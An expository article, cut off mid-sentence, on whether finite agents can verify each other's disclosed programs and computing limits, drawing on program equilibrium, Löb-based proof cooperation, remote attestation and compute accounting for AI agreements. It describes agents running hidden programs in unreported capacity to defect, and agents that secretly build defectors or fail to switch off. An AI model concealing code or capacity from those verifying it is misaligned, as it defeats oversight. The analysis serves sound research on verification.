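# Can finite agents assure each other by disclosing their procedures when reported computing limits must be verified?

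## The problem: trusting a disclosure to be complete

Open-source game theory studies decision-makers who can read each other's decision rules before they act. These are usually computer programs, but some human institutions also fit the description. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) mentions a company that reads another company's bylaws. Each player can, at least in principle, look up what the other will do instead of having to guess, as in ordinary game theory, and this allows forms of cooperation that guessing would not.

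Finite agents are decision-makers with bounded time and memory, which theorists model as programs on machines of limited size. An agent's procedure is the program that turns its observations into actions. Two agents, A and B, have mutual transparency when each can read the other's procedure before acting. Much of the theory assumes this condition. In the set-up of Critch and colleagues, every agent carries a valid copy of its own source code, and the outcome of a game is defined as what each program returns when it receives the other's code as input. No agent in that set-up can hand over the wrong code or run a second program that it hasn't disclosed.

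A real agent might disclose its whole procedure or only part of it. B may read what A discloses, find it perfectly cooperative, and still lose out because of something A left out. Whether A has room for anything undisclosed depends on the size of its machine, and B may know little about that machine beyond what A has reported.

### Two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player either cooperates or defects. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

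| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting. If p is the probability that B cooperates, A's expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from cooperating and 3p from defecting. A therefore has no reason to cooperate, even if it is certain that B will. Disclosure can help only by making B's action depend on A's procedure. This happens in a program equilibrium, where each player's program reads the other's code and neither player can gain by replacing only its own program.

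In the assurance game, by contrast, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does and to hold back otherwise.

| | B cooperates | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A holds back | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

Its other name is the stag hunt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces to a passage in Rousseau: two hunters can bag a stag only together, while either can go off alone and catch a hare. Mutual cooperation is stable, because 3 beats 2. So is mutual holding back, because 1 beats −3. A's best choice therefore turns on p. Cooperating is worth 3p − 3(1 − p), or 6p − 3. Holding back is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Cooperating is at least as good when

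6p − 3 ≥ p + 1, that is, when p ≥ 0.8.

This figure is the assurance threshold, the lowest probability of the other agent's cooperation at which cooperating is best. An agent has assurance when it believes the other will cooperate with at least that probability. An agent with no information treats the other's two actions as equally likely, which puts the probability of cooperation at 0.5. That is below the threshold, so the agent should hold back.

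The two games are more closely related than they appear from the tables. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) argues that in the real world all the standard solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma lead to assurance games, where coordination is still difficult. With conditional programs, for example, B's promise to cooperate just when A does gives A a reason to cooperate only if A is confident enough that the program governs B's action.

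Could B just tell A that it will cooperate? The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in a game of this shape the message carries no information. An agent that means to hold back gets 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if not, so it has as much reason to promise cooperation as an honest agent has. People turn out to be more trusting than that. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, had students in Barcelona play stag hunts with thresholds between 2/3 and 7/8. Without messages they cooperated 35 percent of the time. When one player first sent a written statement of intent, the receivers of a cooperative message cooperated 94 percent of the time, and the senders kept their word just as often. (In a Prisoner's Dilemma the same kind of message achieved very little: senders announced cooperation 80 percent of the time, and 90 percent of all choices were defections.)

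Charness then reversed the order, so that the sender had to commit to an action before writing the message. Cooperation after a cooperative message fell to 52 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the rate in sessions without messages, though groups varied widely. Disclosure between programs looks more like this arrangement, because whatever runs on A's machine is already there by the time A reports on its procedure. The subjects were students rather than programs, but 52 percent is well below 0.8.

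### Three claims in one disclosure

A disclosed program ought to be worth more than a promise, since B can read it and work out what it does. The philosopher David Gauthier considered players whose intentions are fully visible to others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the natural worry: why expect a player to carry out a visible intention if it gains by ignoring it? Code removes the worry to the extent that a machine executes code as written. But that helps B only if the code in B's hands is the code that decides. When A hands over a program, A is in effect claiming three things:

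- This is my procedure.
- This procedure is what runs.
- Nothing else runs that can affect what I do.

Software engineers have good tools for establishing where a program comes from, such as digital signatures, which tie a program to its publisher. But as *VET Your Agent* (2025) points out, a signature guarantees nothing about outputs once execution begins. In remote attestation, the machine reports which program it has loaded, often with the help of a security chip. This still authenticates only the host's account of its own code. A malicious host can substitute another program, tamper with the inputs or forge the outputs. Proving that a given program produced a given output is hard, but the problem at least concerns one identifiable program.

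To show that its disclosure is complete, A would have to prove that it is running nothing else. In a 2023 exchange on the forum LessWrong, *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, the questioner asked what could convince one AI that another is running a particular program. One participant, Max H, answered that this is an empirical fact like any other, which an observer might infer from, say, a dump of the machine's memory. Another, PaulK, suggested auditable computation, in which B may arrive at any time and inspect A's logs, which must agree with the disclosed code and with everything A has visibly done. PaulK added that such logs might prove that A is running certain code, but not that it is running no other code at the same time. To establish that, PaulK thought, B inherently has to know something about A's computational resources.

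Resources matter because every program needs memory and computing time to run. An agent's capacity is the total memory and computing speed it can use. Its reported limit is the capacity it says it has, and its reserve is the capacity it has but has not reported. A hidden program is an undisclosed procedure that runs in the reserve and can affect what the agent does. For example, it might replace the disclosed procedure's output of "cooperate" with "hold back".

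Suppose A reports 64 units of memory and discloses a procedure that fills all 64. Suppose also that the smallest program able to override the disclosed one needs 2 units. If A's capacity really is 64, no hidden program fits. If it is 80, A has a reserve of 16 and ample room. What B needs to know is that A's capacity is below 66, and this is an upper-bound claim: a claim that an agent has at most a certain capacity. (Had the disclosed procedure left part of the 64 units idle, undisclosed code could hide there too, though B might ask A to use up the spare room with work that B can check.)

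*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same distinction for states, separating checks that a state's declarations of computing work are accurate from checks that it has no undeclared work. Undeclared work may run on chip clusters that the state has declared or on clusters it has never mentioned. A's reserve could likewise be extra memory in the machine that B has seen, or a second machine in another building.

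*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator might argue that so much chip time has gone into verified, harmless work that too little remains for a violation. This remainder is the total chip time minus the verified time, so any error in the total makes it wrong too. The argument can also fail when the total is correct, because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, and an operator could exploit the gap between the operations a workload needs and those the chips perform.

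Nuclear inspection is a historical example of disclosures whose completeness went largely unchecked. The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, acknowledges that the safeguards it had developed through the early 1990s had limited ability to verify that states' declarations were complete. Inspectors then discovered a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq. The agency has since obtained wider access, but it is still harder to establish that a declaration is complete than that the declared material is in peaceful use. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol that grants this access. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for 75 of these states, but could conclude this only about declared material for another 61.

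### The regress of reports

So B tries to determine A's capacity. This makes A the prover, the agent whose claim is being checked, and B the verifier, the agent checking it.

1. A reports its limit: 64 units.
2. B cannot settle for the report, because an agent with a hidden program would send the same one. B needs a check. Say B writes a small program that measures memory and asks A to run it.
3. The check depends on an assumption about A's machine. A measuring program finds out about memory by querying the machine underneath it. If A runs it inside a simulated machine with 64 units, it returns 64 whatever A's capacity may be. B has to assume that A runs the program directly on the hardware and that the hardware returns correct answers.
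4. B's only ground for that assumption is A's description of its hardware. The description is one more report from A, and it needs a check as much as the original figure did.

B can keep repeating this with better checks, but as long as each check relies on something B knows only from A, each round leaves B with a new report to verify.

*Secure and trusted white-box verification* (2016) illustrates the problem with a scheme that lets an outsider verify a developer's software, provided that the developer runs a prescribed encoding algorithm. A dishonest developer could run a different algorithm, so the scheme adds a checker. But the developer also runs the checker, and could replace that too. The paper solves this with a publicly known certificate that any third party can use to test whether the developer behaved honestly. This works for one named computation, but it doesn't show what else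 the developer's computer was doing in the meantime, which is what B wants to know about A.

B's own report has the same problem. A should cooperate in the assurance game only if it puts the probability of B's cooperation at 0.8 or higher, so it needs to know B's capacity. But the check A asks for relies on B's description of B's machine, and exchanging unverified reports makes neither more reliable. One agent's doubt can also stop the other from cooperating. Even an honest A with no reserve will hold back if it expects B to remain unconvinced, because cooperating alone has a payoff of −3.

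One participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* hoped to avoid this problem by having the two agents build a third to act for both, in a neutral place they can both observe. Another objected that either builder could still secretly make a defecting agent, or fail to switch itself off afterwards. This objection seems only partly right, since joint construction does help B know what the new agent is, though it doesn't show that A has no other agent.

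### Two other regresses

The regress of reports is different from the regress of mutual simulation, which can arise when programs read each other's code. An obvious program for the Prisoner's Dilemma runs the opponent's program and copies its answer. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, who works on such programs, explains that if both players submit this one, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and neither ever produces an answer. Better programs avoid this loop. Critch and colleagues, for example, study agents that search for a proof about the opponent's action, up to a fixed length, and fall back on a default if they find none. The loop can arise and be fixed while both source codes are fully visible, so A and B could solve it completely without learning anything about each other's memory.

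Beliefs about beliefs also create a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with Liz and Robert, who have lost each other in a department store. Robert should try the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there. She will go only if she is confident enough that he will, so he needs expectations about her expectations, and so on.

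Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, found the same tower of higher-order expectations in games whose players lack information about each other's payoffs or, closer to the present case, about each other's "physical facilities". He replaced the tower with a lottery, in which chance draws the players' unknown features from a single probability distribution at the start of the game. Each player sees only its own features, but all of them know the distribution.

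Capacity fits easily into such a lottery. Suppose both agents know that there is a 30 percent chance that A has a hidden program that will hold back. Then B can put the probability of A's cooperation at no more than 0.7 and should hold back. B can use Harsanyi's construction to decide how to act on the 30 percent figure, but the construction takes that figure as an input. The regress of reports concerns where B could get evidence for the figure when all the available evidence comes from A.

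### Whether disclosures can be enough

Engineers who build secure computers face a similar chain of checks, and they end it by assuming that some component can be trusted. *What is Trusted Computing?* (Segall, 2012) lists two broad reasons to trust a component: reliable evidence, or "out-of-band assumptions", which come from outside the chain of evidence. A component trusted because of such assumptions is a root of trust. NIST's *Roots of Trust* calls these components inherently trusted and concludes that they must be secure by design. AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian glossary, gives the international standard's definition, under which the component always has to behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". A company that picks its own supplier may find this tolerable, but B did not pick A's hardware, and A is the party that B has reason to doubt.

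B could instead use an outside premise, a fact about A's hardware that B knows by some means other than A's reports. For example, B may have watched the factory assemble the machine, or may meter the electricity that goes into it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows how much can depend on such facts in one physical setting. Its energy bound on hidden work is, roughly, the uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses, divided by the least energy a hidden operation could use. Declarations can tighten the bound by narrowing the uncertainty, especially if the verifier re-runs the declared work. Only measurements of the hardware as a whole, such as its clock speed and voltage, can tighten it by raising the minimum energy per hidden operation.

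The question for A and B is more general, since it does not depend on any one way of measuring. Suppose they may exchange any disclosures, including procedures, logs and answers to each other's challenges, and that either might have a reserve. Can these exchanges alone end the regress and bring both agents to the assurance threshold, or does each need at least one outside premise about the other's machine?

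## What complete disclosure would achieve

Suppose for now that A and B don't need to verify each other's disclosures. Each discloses its whole procedure and runs nothing else. The payoffs of the two games are unchanged, but each agent's action can now depend on the other's procedure. How much cooperation does that make possible?

### Cooperating with those who would cooperate

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer chooses the action with the highest immediate payoff, so it always defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Suppose a fraction q of the population are constrained maximizers and everyone can see everyone else's disposition. With the payoffs given earlier, a constrained maximizer earns 2 against other constrained maximizers and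 0 against the rest, or 2q on average. A straightforward maximizer earns 0 against everyone, because nobody cooperates with it. If dispositions were invisible, it could earn 3 against every constrained maximizer it fooled.

The philosopher Peter Danielson accepted most of this. According to *No Place to Hide* (1996), he and Gauthier agreed that nice players finish first, though Danielson added that the nicest ones need not. He also saw a difficulty in saying what a conditional cooperator does. If two players each follow the rule "cooperate if the other cooperates", the rule is consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In *The Visible Hand of Morality* (1988), a review of Gauthier's book, he quotes the game theorist Anatol Rapoport as saying that if each player picks the move it expects from the other, no referee can work out the result.

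Danielson wrote the players as programs in PROLOG, a language in which one program can look up another program's rules. His "selfsame cooperator" cooperates with anyone who holds the same conditional commitment towards it. When Al meets Betty, Al's program looks in Betty's for the rule "cooperate with X if X is a selfsame cooperator towards me". It only has to find the text of that rule, not work out whether the rule's condition holds, which would lead back to Al. The test therefore ends, and both players cooperate.

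Danielson also designed the reciprocal cooperator, a program that cooperates only with players that are also selective about whom they cooperate with. It defects against a player that cooperates with everybody, earning 3 where a constrained maximizer would earn 2. Danielson claimed that this strategy solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, but acknowledged that nobody had yet tested it against the devious strategies a tournament brings out.

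A diagonal argument rules out an ideal reciprocator, a program that cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with it. For any candidate R that always reaches a decision, we can write a program, Contrary, that computes what R does on reading Contrary's code and then does the opposite. R therefore either cooperates with a defector or defects against a cooperator. Contrary needs more computing time than R, but given that time, the construction works against every such candidate.

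Every reciprocator therefore misjudges some opponents, and different reciprocators can misjudge different ones, so there is no unique reciprocal strategy. The designer can choose which kind of mistake to risk. An agent that fears exploitation will prefer occasionally defecting against a cooperator to cooperating with a defector.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The most cautious choice is to cooperate only with a copy of oneself. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which every program receives its opponent's code. His MIRROR program cooperates if that code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. To make this comparison, the program must in effect contain its own text. It does this with two parts, the second of which is a copy of the first in quotation marks. The program then checks whether its opponent's text consists of the quoted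 passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC and noted that R. P. McAfee had independently found the same result in 1984.

Howard's payoffs were 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. With five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors, every program plays nine games. A defector scores 1 in each game, for a total of 9. A copy of MIRROR scores 2 in each of its four games against other copies and 1 in each of its five games against defectors, for a total of 13.

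Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used the same program to define the equilibrium concept introduced earlier. Suppose both players submit it in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 and 0. The texts match, so each player earns 2. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program defects, which leaves A with at most 0. So neither player can gain by switching programs, and they cooperate in a single round without the threat of later punishment.

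His second theorem is a "folk theorem", game theorists' name for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player's threat point is 0. Tennenholtz proved that players can reach a combination of payoffs in program equilibrium exactly when some choice of (possibly random) actions produces those payoffs and every player gets at least its threat point. The construction extends the copy test. Each program contains the agreed action for every player and a punishment for every possible deviator. The players take their agreed actions if all the program texts match, and if one differs, the others punish its owner.

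This allows both fair and lopsided agreements. For example, A could always cooperate while B tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate. A would then earn 0.5 on average and B 2.5, and A would still have no better program to submit, because any change would leave it with 0 at best. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so A and B still have to settle on mutual cooperation even though complete disclosure makes it available.

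The agents would also have to agree on the exact text of their program. Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to a self-recognising program creates a new type that cooperates only with its own copies. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of acceptable texts, but someone would have to work out beforehand which texts belong on it. Two finite agents built separately for different machines would almost certainly fail the copy test, even if both were willing to cooperate.

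### Running the other program

A cares about how B's program acts, regardless of how its author wrote it. The obvious way to find out is to run it, but if B's program also runs A's, each simulation starts another inside it, creating the endless loop in Oesterheld's earlier example.

Simulation works if only one side attempts it. Howard imagined "superior" programs, run on fast computers, that forecast a slower opponent's move and then make the same move. The slower program therefore does best by cooperating. But a still faster program could forecast the superior one, so Howard concluded that no program would be superior to all the others.

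Two programs can simulate each other without running forever if each uses a little randomness. Each program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its answer. Levine (2026) describes programs of this kind in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians. When two of them meet, each level of the simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so with ε = 0.05 the chain runs for 20 levels on average. The program at the lowest level cooperates and each level above copies the one below, so both programs always cooperate once the chain ends.

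A program of this kind can be exploited slightly. An opponent that always defects will find it cooperating with probability ε, and so gets 3ε on average, or 0.15 in this example. That is far below the 2 it would get by cooperating. In the assurance game, though, the program will occasionally cooperate alone and get −3. A finite agent also can't guarantee that the chain of simulations will end before its time or memory runs out. With ε = 0.05, about 0.6 percent of chains run past 100 levels, and the agent needs a rule for those cases. Levine reports that supporters of simulation still consider it more robust and less mind-bending than reasoning about the other program without running it.

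### Looking for a proof

Critch and colleagues study a program they call DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It reads the opponent's code and searches every proof of up to k symbols in a fixed formal system, such as an extension of Peano Arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers). It cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

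No opponent can exploit DUPOC(k) if the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. DUPOC(k) cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, and soundness guarantees that the opponent does. This holds for every k and every opponent, so DUPOC(k) never receives −3 in the assurance game.

DUPOC(k) can be too strict if the limit k is small. With k = 10, it defects even against a program that always cooperates, because the proof that the program cooperates needs more than ten symbols. A limit of a billion leaves ample room for that proof.

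When DUPOC(k) plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 percent predicted that both searches would run out and both programs would defect.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem is that the system can then prove φ itself. Barasz and colleagues apply it to FairBot, a version of DUPOC with no limit on the length of proofs. Take two FairBots and let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". Anyone who reads the code can see that a proof of φ would lead both programs to cooperate, and the formal system can establish this too. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore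 proves φ. Both searches succeed. (Vladimir Slepnev had found this proof earlier, in an unpublished draft.)

FairBot could search forever, so no finite agent can run it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) supplied the version of Löb's theorem that finite agents need. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the system can prove, for all large k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Here p(k) is "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy", and the supposition follows directly from DUPOC's code.

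In this argument, a proof is "short" if it fits within a chosen length that grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k.

1. Construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a short proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose ψ has a short proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove, at somewhat greater length, that ψ has a short proof. Together these yield a proof that both programs cooperate. For large k, it fits within k symbols.
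3. Both programs would then find that proof and cooperate. So if ψ has a short proof, both programs cooperate.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is equivalent to ψ, so the steps so far amount to a proof of ψ. They cover all large k at once in a fixed number of symbols. Applying them to one particular k adds only about log k symbols, roughly the space it takes to write k down. For large k, the result is therefore a short proof of ψ.
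5. By step 3, both programs cooperate.

The proof uses a single sentence, ψ, that refers to itself, so it does not need the series of proofs about proofs that the students expected, which would have been too long for any finite k.

Critch and colleagues sketch how this might work between institutions. In their example, two companies each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will. After inspecting each other's policies and staff, they sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Each company reads it, concludes the other will cooperate, and cooperates too. The statement contains no penalties, and its reasoning is circular but valid given the policies.

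Cooperation of this kind is a program equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player facing DUPOC(k) can never earn 3, so it can't do better than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation. In the assurance game, both players earn 3, the highest payoff in the table. An agent that has proved the other will cooperate can assign that outcome a probability of 1, which is above the threshold.

It also allows for far more differences between the programs than a copy test does. Critch proved that two differently written programs cooperate if each is "fair", meaning that it cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate, within a length that allows for the size of the opponent's code. The two programs may use different search limits, provided that both limits are large enough. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programs can even use different formal systems.

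Surprisingly, a more generous default does worse. Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It never exploits anyone. But the same theorem applies with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so for large k, two copies of CUPOD(k) each prove that the other will defect, and both defect.

The theorem guarantees that a threshold for k exists but doesn't give its value, and Levine lists finding an explicit figure as an open problem. The search is also a practical concern, because trying every string of symbols takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that the order of the search doesn't matter, and that programs which try the right proof first will finish in a fraction of a second. A and B could therefore attach the proof to their disclosures, so that each would only have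 to check it.

### Failed searches are expensive to certify

FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, so it misses the extra payoff of 1 that Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would get by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get that payoff. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

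Suppose the opponent is FairBot, which defects against an unconditional defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot must show that Peano Arithmetic can't prove the false statement "the defector cooperates". That amounts to proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic can't do if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot make this one check in a stronger system, which has the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an extra axiom.

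For finite agents, the difficulty is instead the length of the proof. A search limited to k symbols covers finitely many strings, so if it fails, a long enough proof can always certify the failure. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that this proof sometimes has to be longer than k symbols. Their example is AntiBot, a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that AntiBot defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

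If AntiBot's search found a proof that AntiBot defects, AntiBot would defect, because the proof system is sound. But a successful search makes AntiBot cooperate, so the search must fail, and AntiBot defects. Since the search covers every proof of at most k symbols, no proof that short shows that AntiBot defects. A proof of at most k symbols therefore cannot always certify what a program does after a failed search of length k.

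No one knows in general how much longer the certificates must be. Duclaux and colleagues trace the question to the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". The system can prove this sentence for each particular n, and Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some constant ε above 0 (not the probability ε used earlier). Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether about n symbols are enough.

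This can make an agent miss a chance to cooperate. One test program, CupodTrollBot, searches for a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. It cooperates with DUPOC(k) because the codes of DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) differ, which a person reading them can see at once. But DUPOC(k) has to prove that the search fails, which means ruling out every faulty proof of up to k symbols that the two codes are the same. If that proof of failure doesn't fit within k, DUPOC(k) defects against a program that would have cooperated. It is also uncertain whether a finite version of PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC(k), or even with its own copy, because that depends on whether such proofs of failure fit.

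An agent can raise its search limit, but it can't switch to a stronger proof system as PrudentBot did. Full disclosure gives B all the information it needs to predict A, but the prediction may take more computation than B can perform. B's mistakes are at least cautious ones, because it holds back when it fails to find a proof.

### The machine-checked results

People's intuitions about these games are poor, and published analyses contain mistakes too. Duclaux and colleagues therefore rebuilt the theory in Lean, a language whose core program checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. More than half of the lines went into one part of the bounded Löb argument, the claim in step 2 that a system can check its own proofs with moderate resources. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the resources needed grow in proportion to the length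 of the proof. The Lean version proves a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument uses it only for proofs that are very short compared with k.

The table below shows the outcomes among four of the programs when k is large. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the row program's action is listed first.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DUPOC(k) | CUPOD(k) |
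|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Always defects | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| DUPOC(k) | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| CUPOD(k) | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

It had been an open problem what happens when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k). CUPOD(k) is DUPOC(k) with the two actions exchanged throughout, and Duclaux and colleagues designed their formal system so that exchanging the actions turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC(k), DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

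Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and they expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Another result shows that it instead defects against everyone once k is large enough. A proof of the conditional would make the program defect, which would make the conditional trivially true, so Löb's theorem applies again.

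The Lean library covers 12 programs and 78 pairings, and it settles 69 of the pairings. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether a certificate of a failed search fits within the limit.

Duclaux and colleagues also asked which equilibrium a population would reach. They took eight programs, used the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the table in the previous section, and let programs with above-average earnings spread. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation. That share fell to 97.5 percent with a library of ten programs, and to 95.9 percent when the certificates were assumed to fit. This somewhat eases the worry that Tennenholtz's theorem allows many equilibria, but A and B meet only once and have no population to learn from.

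### The code that acts

All these results require that the code an agent reads is the code that acts. Tennenholtz has the players hand their programs to a shared computer, which lets the programs read each other and then runs them. Howard's tournament works the same way. Critch and colleagues assume this in their set-up. Duclaux and colleagues instead relax the assumption that programs see each other completely, and they prove that disclosure adds no new equilibrium outcomes if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees.

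A and B have no shared computer. Suppose A sends B the text of DUPOC(k) but runs a program that always defects. B does run DUPOC(k). It reads the text, finds a correct proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates with a copy of itself, and cooperates. Because A never ran the program the proof was about, B receives −1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or −3 in the assurance game.

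## Find out whether the agreement depends on the other's limit

A's reserve endangers B only if A can gain something by using it. Some agreements hold because neither agent has the memory or time to exploit the other, and a small reserve can break them. Other agreements leave nothing to exploit, however much capacity an agent has. B should therefore find out which kind of agreement it has with A before it tries to measure A's machine.

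### A hundred rounds of tit-for-tat

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier table 100 times and add up their payoffs. Both know there will be exactly 100 rounds. They have agreed to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. If both keep to this, they cooperate in every round and earn 200 each.

If neither agent has a computing limit, the agreement collapses. A gains 1 by defecting in round 100, because B has no later round in which to retaliate. B can work this out and has the same reason to defect. Neither then loses anything by defecting in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, points out that both players defect in every round in every equilibrium of this game, although people who play it in experiments cooperate to some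 extent.

An agent that defects in round 100 and not before has to keep track of the rounds, which takes memory. A simple model of such an agent is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and starts in one of them. Each state determines an action, and the current state and the other player's action together determine the next state. The automaton stores nothing else about the game, so the number of states measures its memory. Tit-for-tat needs two states, a cooperating state that it enters whenever the other player cooperates and a defecting state that it enters whenever the other player defects.

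Suppose each agent has at least 2 states and at most 99, and B plays tit-for-tat. Can A earn more than 200?

With these payoffs, a player receives 3 whenever the other cooperates and pays 1 whenever it cooperates itself. (Mutual cooperation, for example, is worth 3 − 1 = 2.) Each time A cooperates in rounds 1 to 99, it pays 1 and receives 3 in the next round, when B copies it. B also cooperates in round 1 whatever A does, which gives A another 3. So if A cooperates in c of the first 99 rounds, its total is

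- 3 + 2c if it defects in round 100;
- 2 + 2c if it cooperates in round 100.

Tit-for-tat cooperates throughout, so c is 99 and the total is 200. Any defection in the first 99 rounds lowers c to 98 or less and the total to 199 at most. The only sequence of actions that earns more than 200 is cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting, which earns 201.

An automaton with 99 states or fewer can't produce that sequence. It has fewer states than there are rounds, so by the pigeonhole principle it must be in the same state in at least two of the 100 rounds, say rounds 40 and 90. If A cooperates for the first 99 rounds, B cooperates in all 100, so A's automaton receives the same input every time. It must then go through the same states after round 40 as after round 90, so if it defects in round 100, it has already defected in round 50. The same argument works for any other pair of rounds.

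A therefore can't get 201, and any defection it can carry out gets it 199 or less. The same is true of B, so the two tit-for-tat automata are in equilibrium. Both *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) and the lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* give the general condition that each automaton must have at least 2 states and fewer states than there are rounds.

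### One unreported state

Now suppose A reports 99 states but has 100. It can arrange them in a chain, with 99 that cooperate followed by one that defects. A then earns 201 and B earns 197, because B gets −1 instead of 2 in the last round. B can't detect the extra state by watching A play, since A makes the same moves as tit-for-tat until the last round.

Merely suspecting that A's machine has a hidden state can give B a reason to defect first, even if B's own report was honest. If B has 99 states and expects A to defect in round 100, B can cooperate for 98 rounds and defect in the last two. That earns B 199 instead of 197.

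If both agents have at least 100 states, they both defect in every round of any pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each agent uses a definite automaton rather than picking one at random. If someone did cooperate in a pure equilibrium, there would be a last round in which this happened. A player that cooperates in that round could switch to a fixed list of 100 actions, which takes 100 states. The list repeats the player's original actions before that round and defects from that round on. The other automaton receives the same inputs as before until that round is over, so its action in that round doesn't change and the player gains 1. In all later rounds both players were already defecting for a payoff of 0, and a defector never gets less than 0. The switch therefore raises the player's total payoff, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

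The agreement is even more sensitive to the limit in a physical machine, because memory comes in bits and one unreported bit is enough to break the agreement. A 6-bit memory has 64 possible states, too few to count to 100, while a 7-bit memory has 128.

### Larger machines and longer games

Cooperation can survive even when the players' automata have many more states than the game has rounds, if the players choose their automata at random. Neyman proved this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Halpern's *Computer Science and Game Theory* (2008) summarises the result for a game of n rounds in which mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player per round. If both automata have between n^(1/k) and n^k states, for some number k, and the game is long enough for that k, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3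 − 1/k per round. With k = 4 and 10,000 rounds, the automata can have from 10 to 10^16 states, and each player averages more than 2.75 if 10,000 rounds are enough.

The trick is to keep the players' memory busy. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, explains that Neyman's machines waste their states on an initial string of actions, a kind of password, and so can't identify the point near the end at which defecting would pay. The economics of this are clearest in a later proof by the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, which *Rationality and Complexity* outlines:

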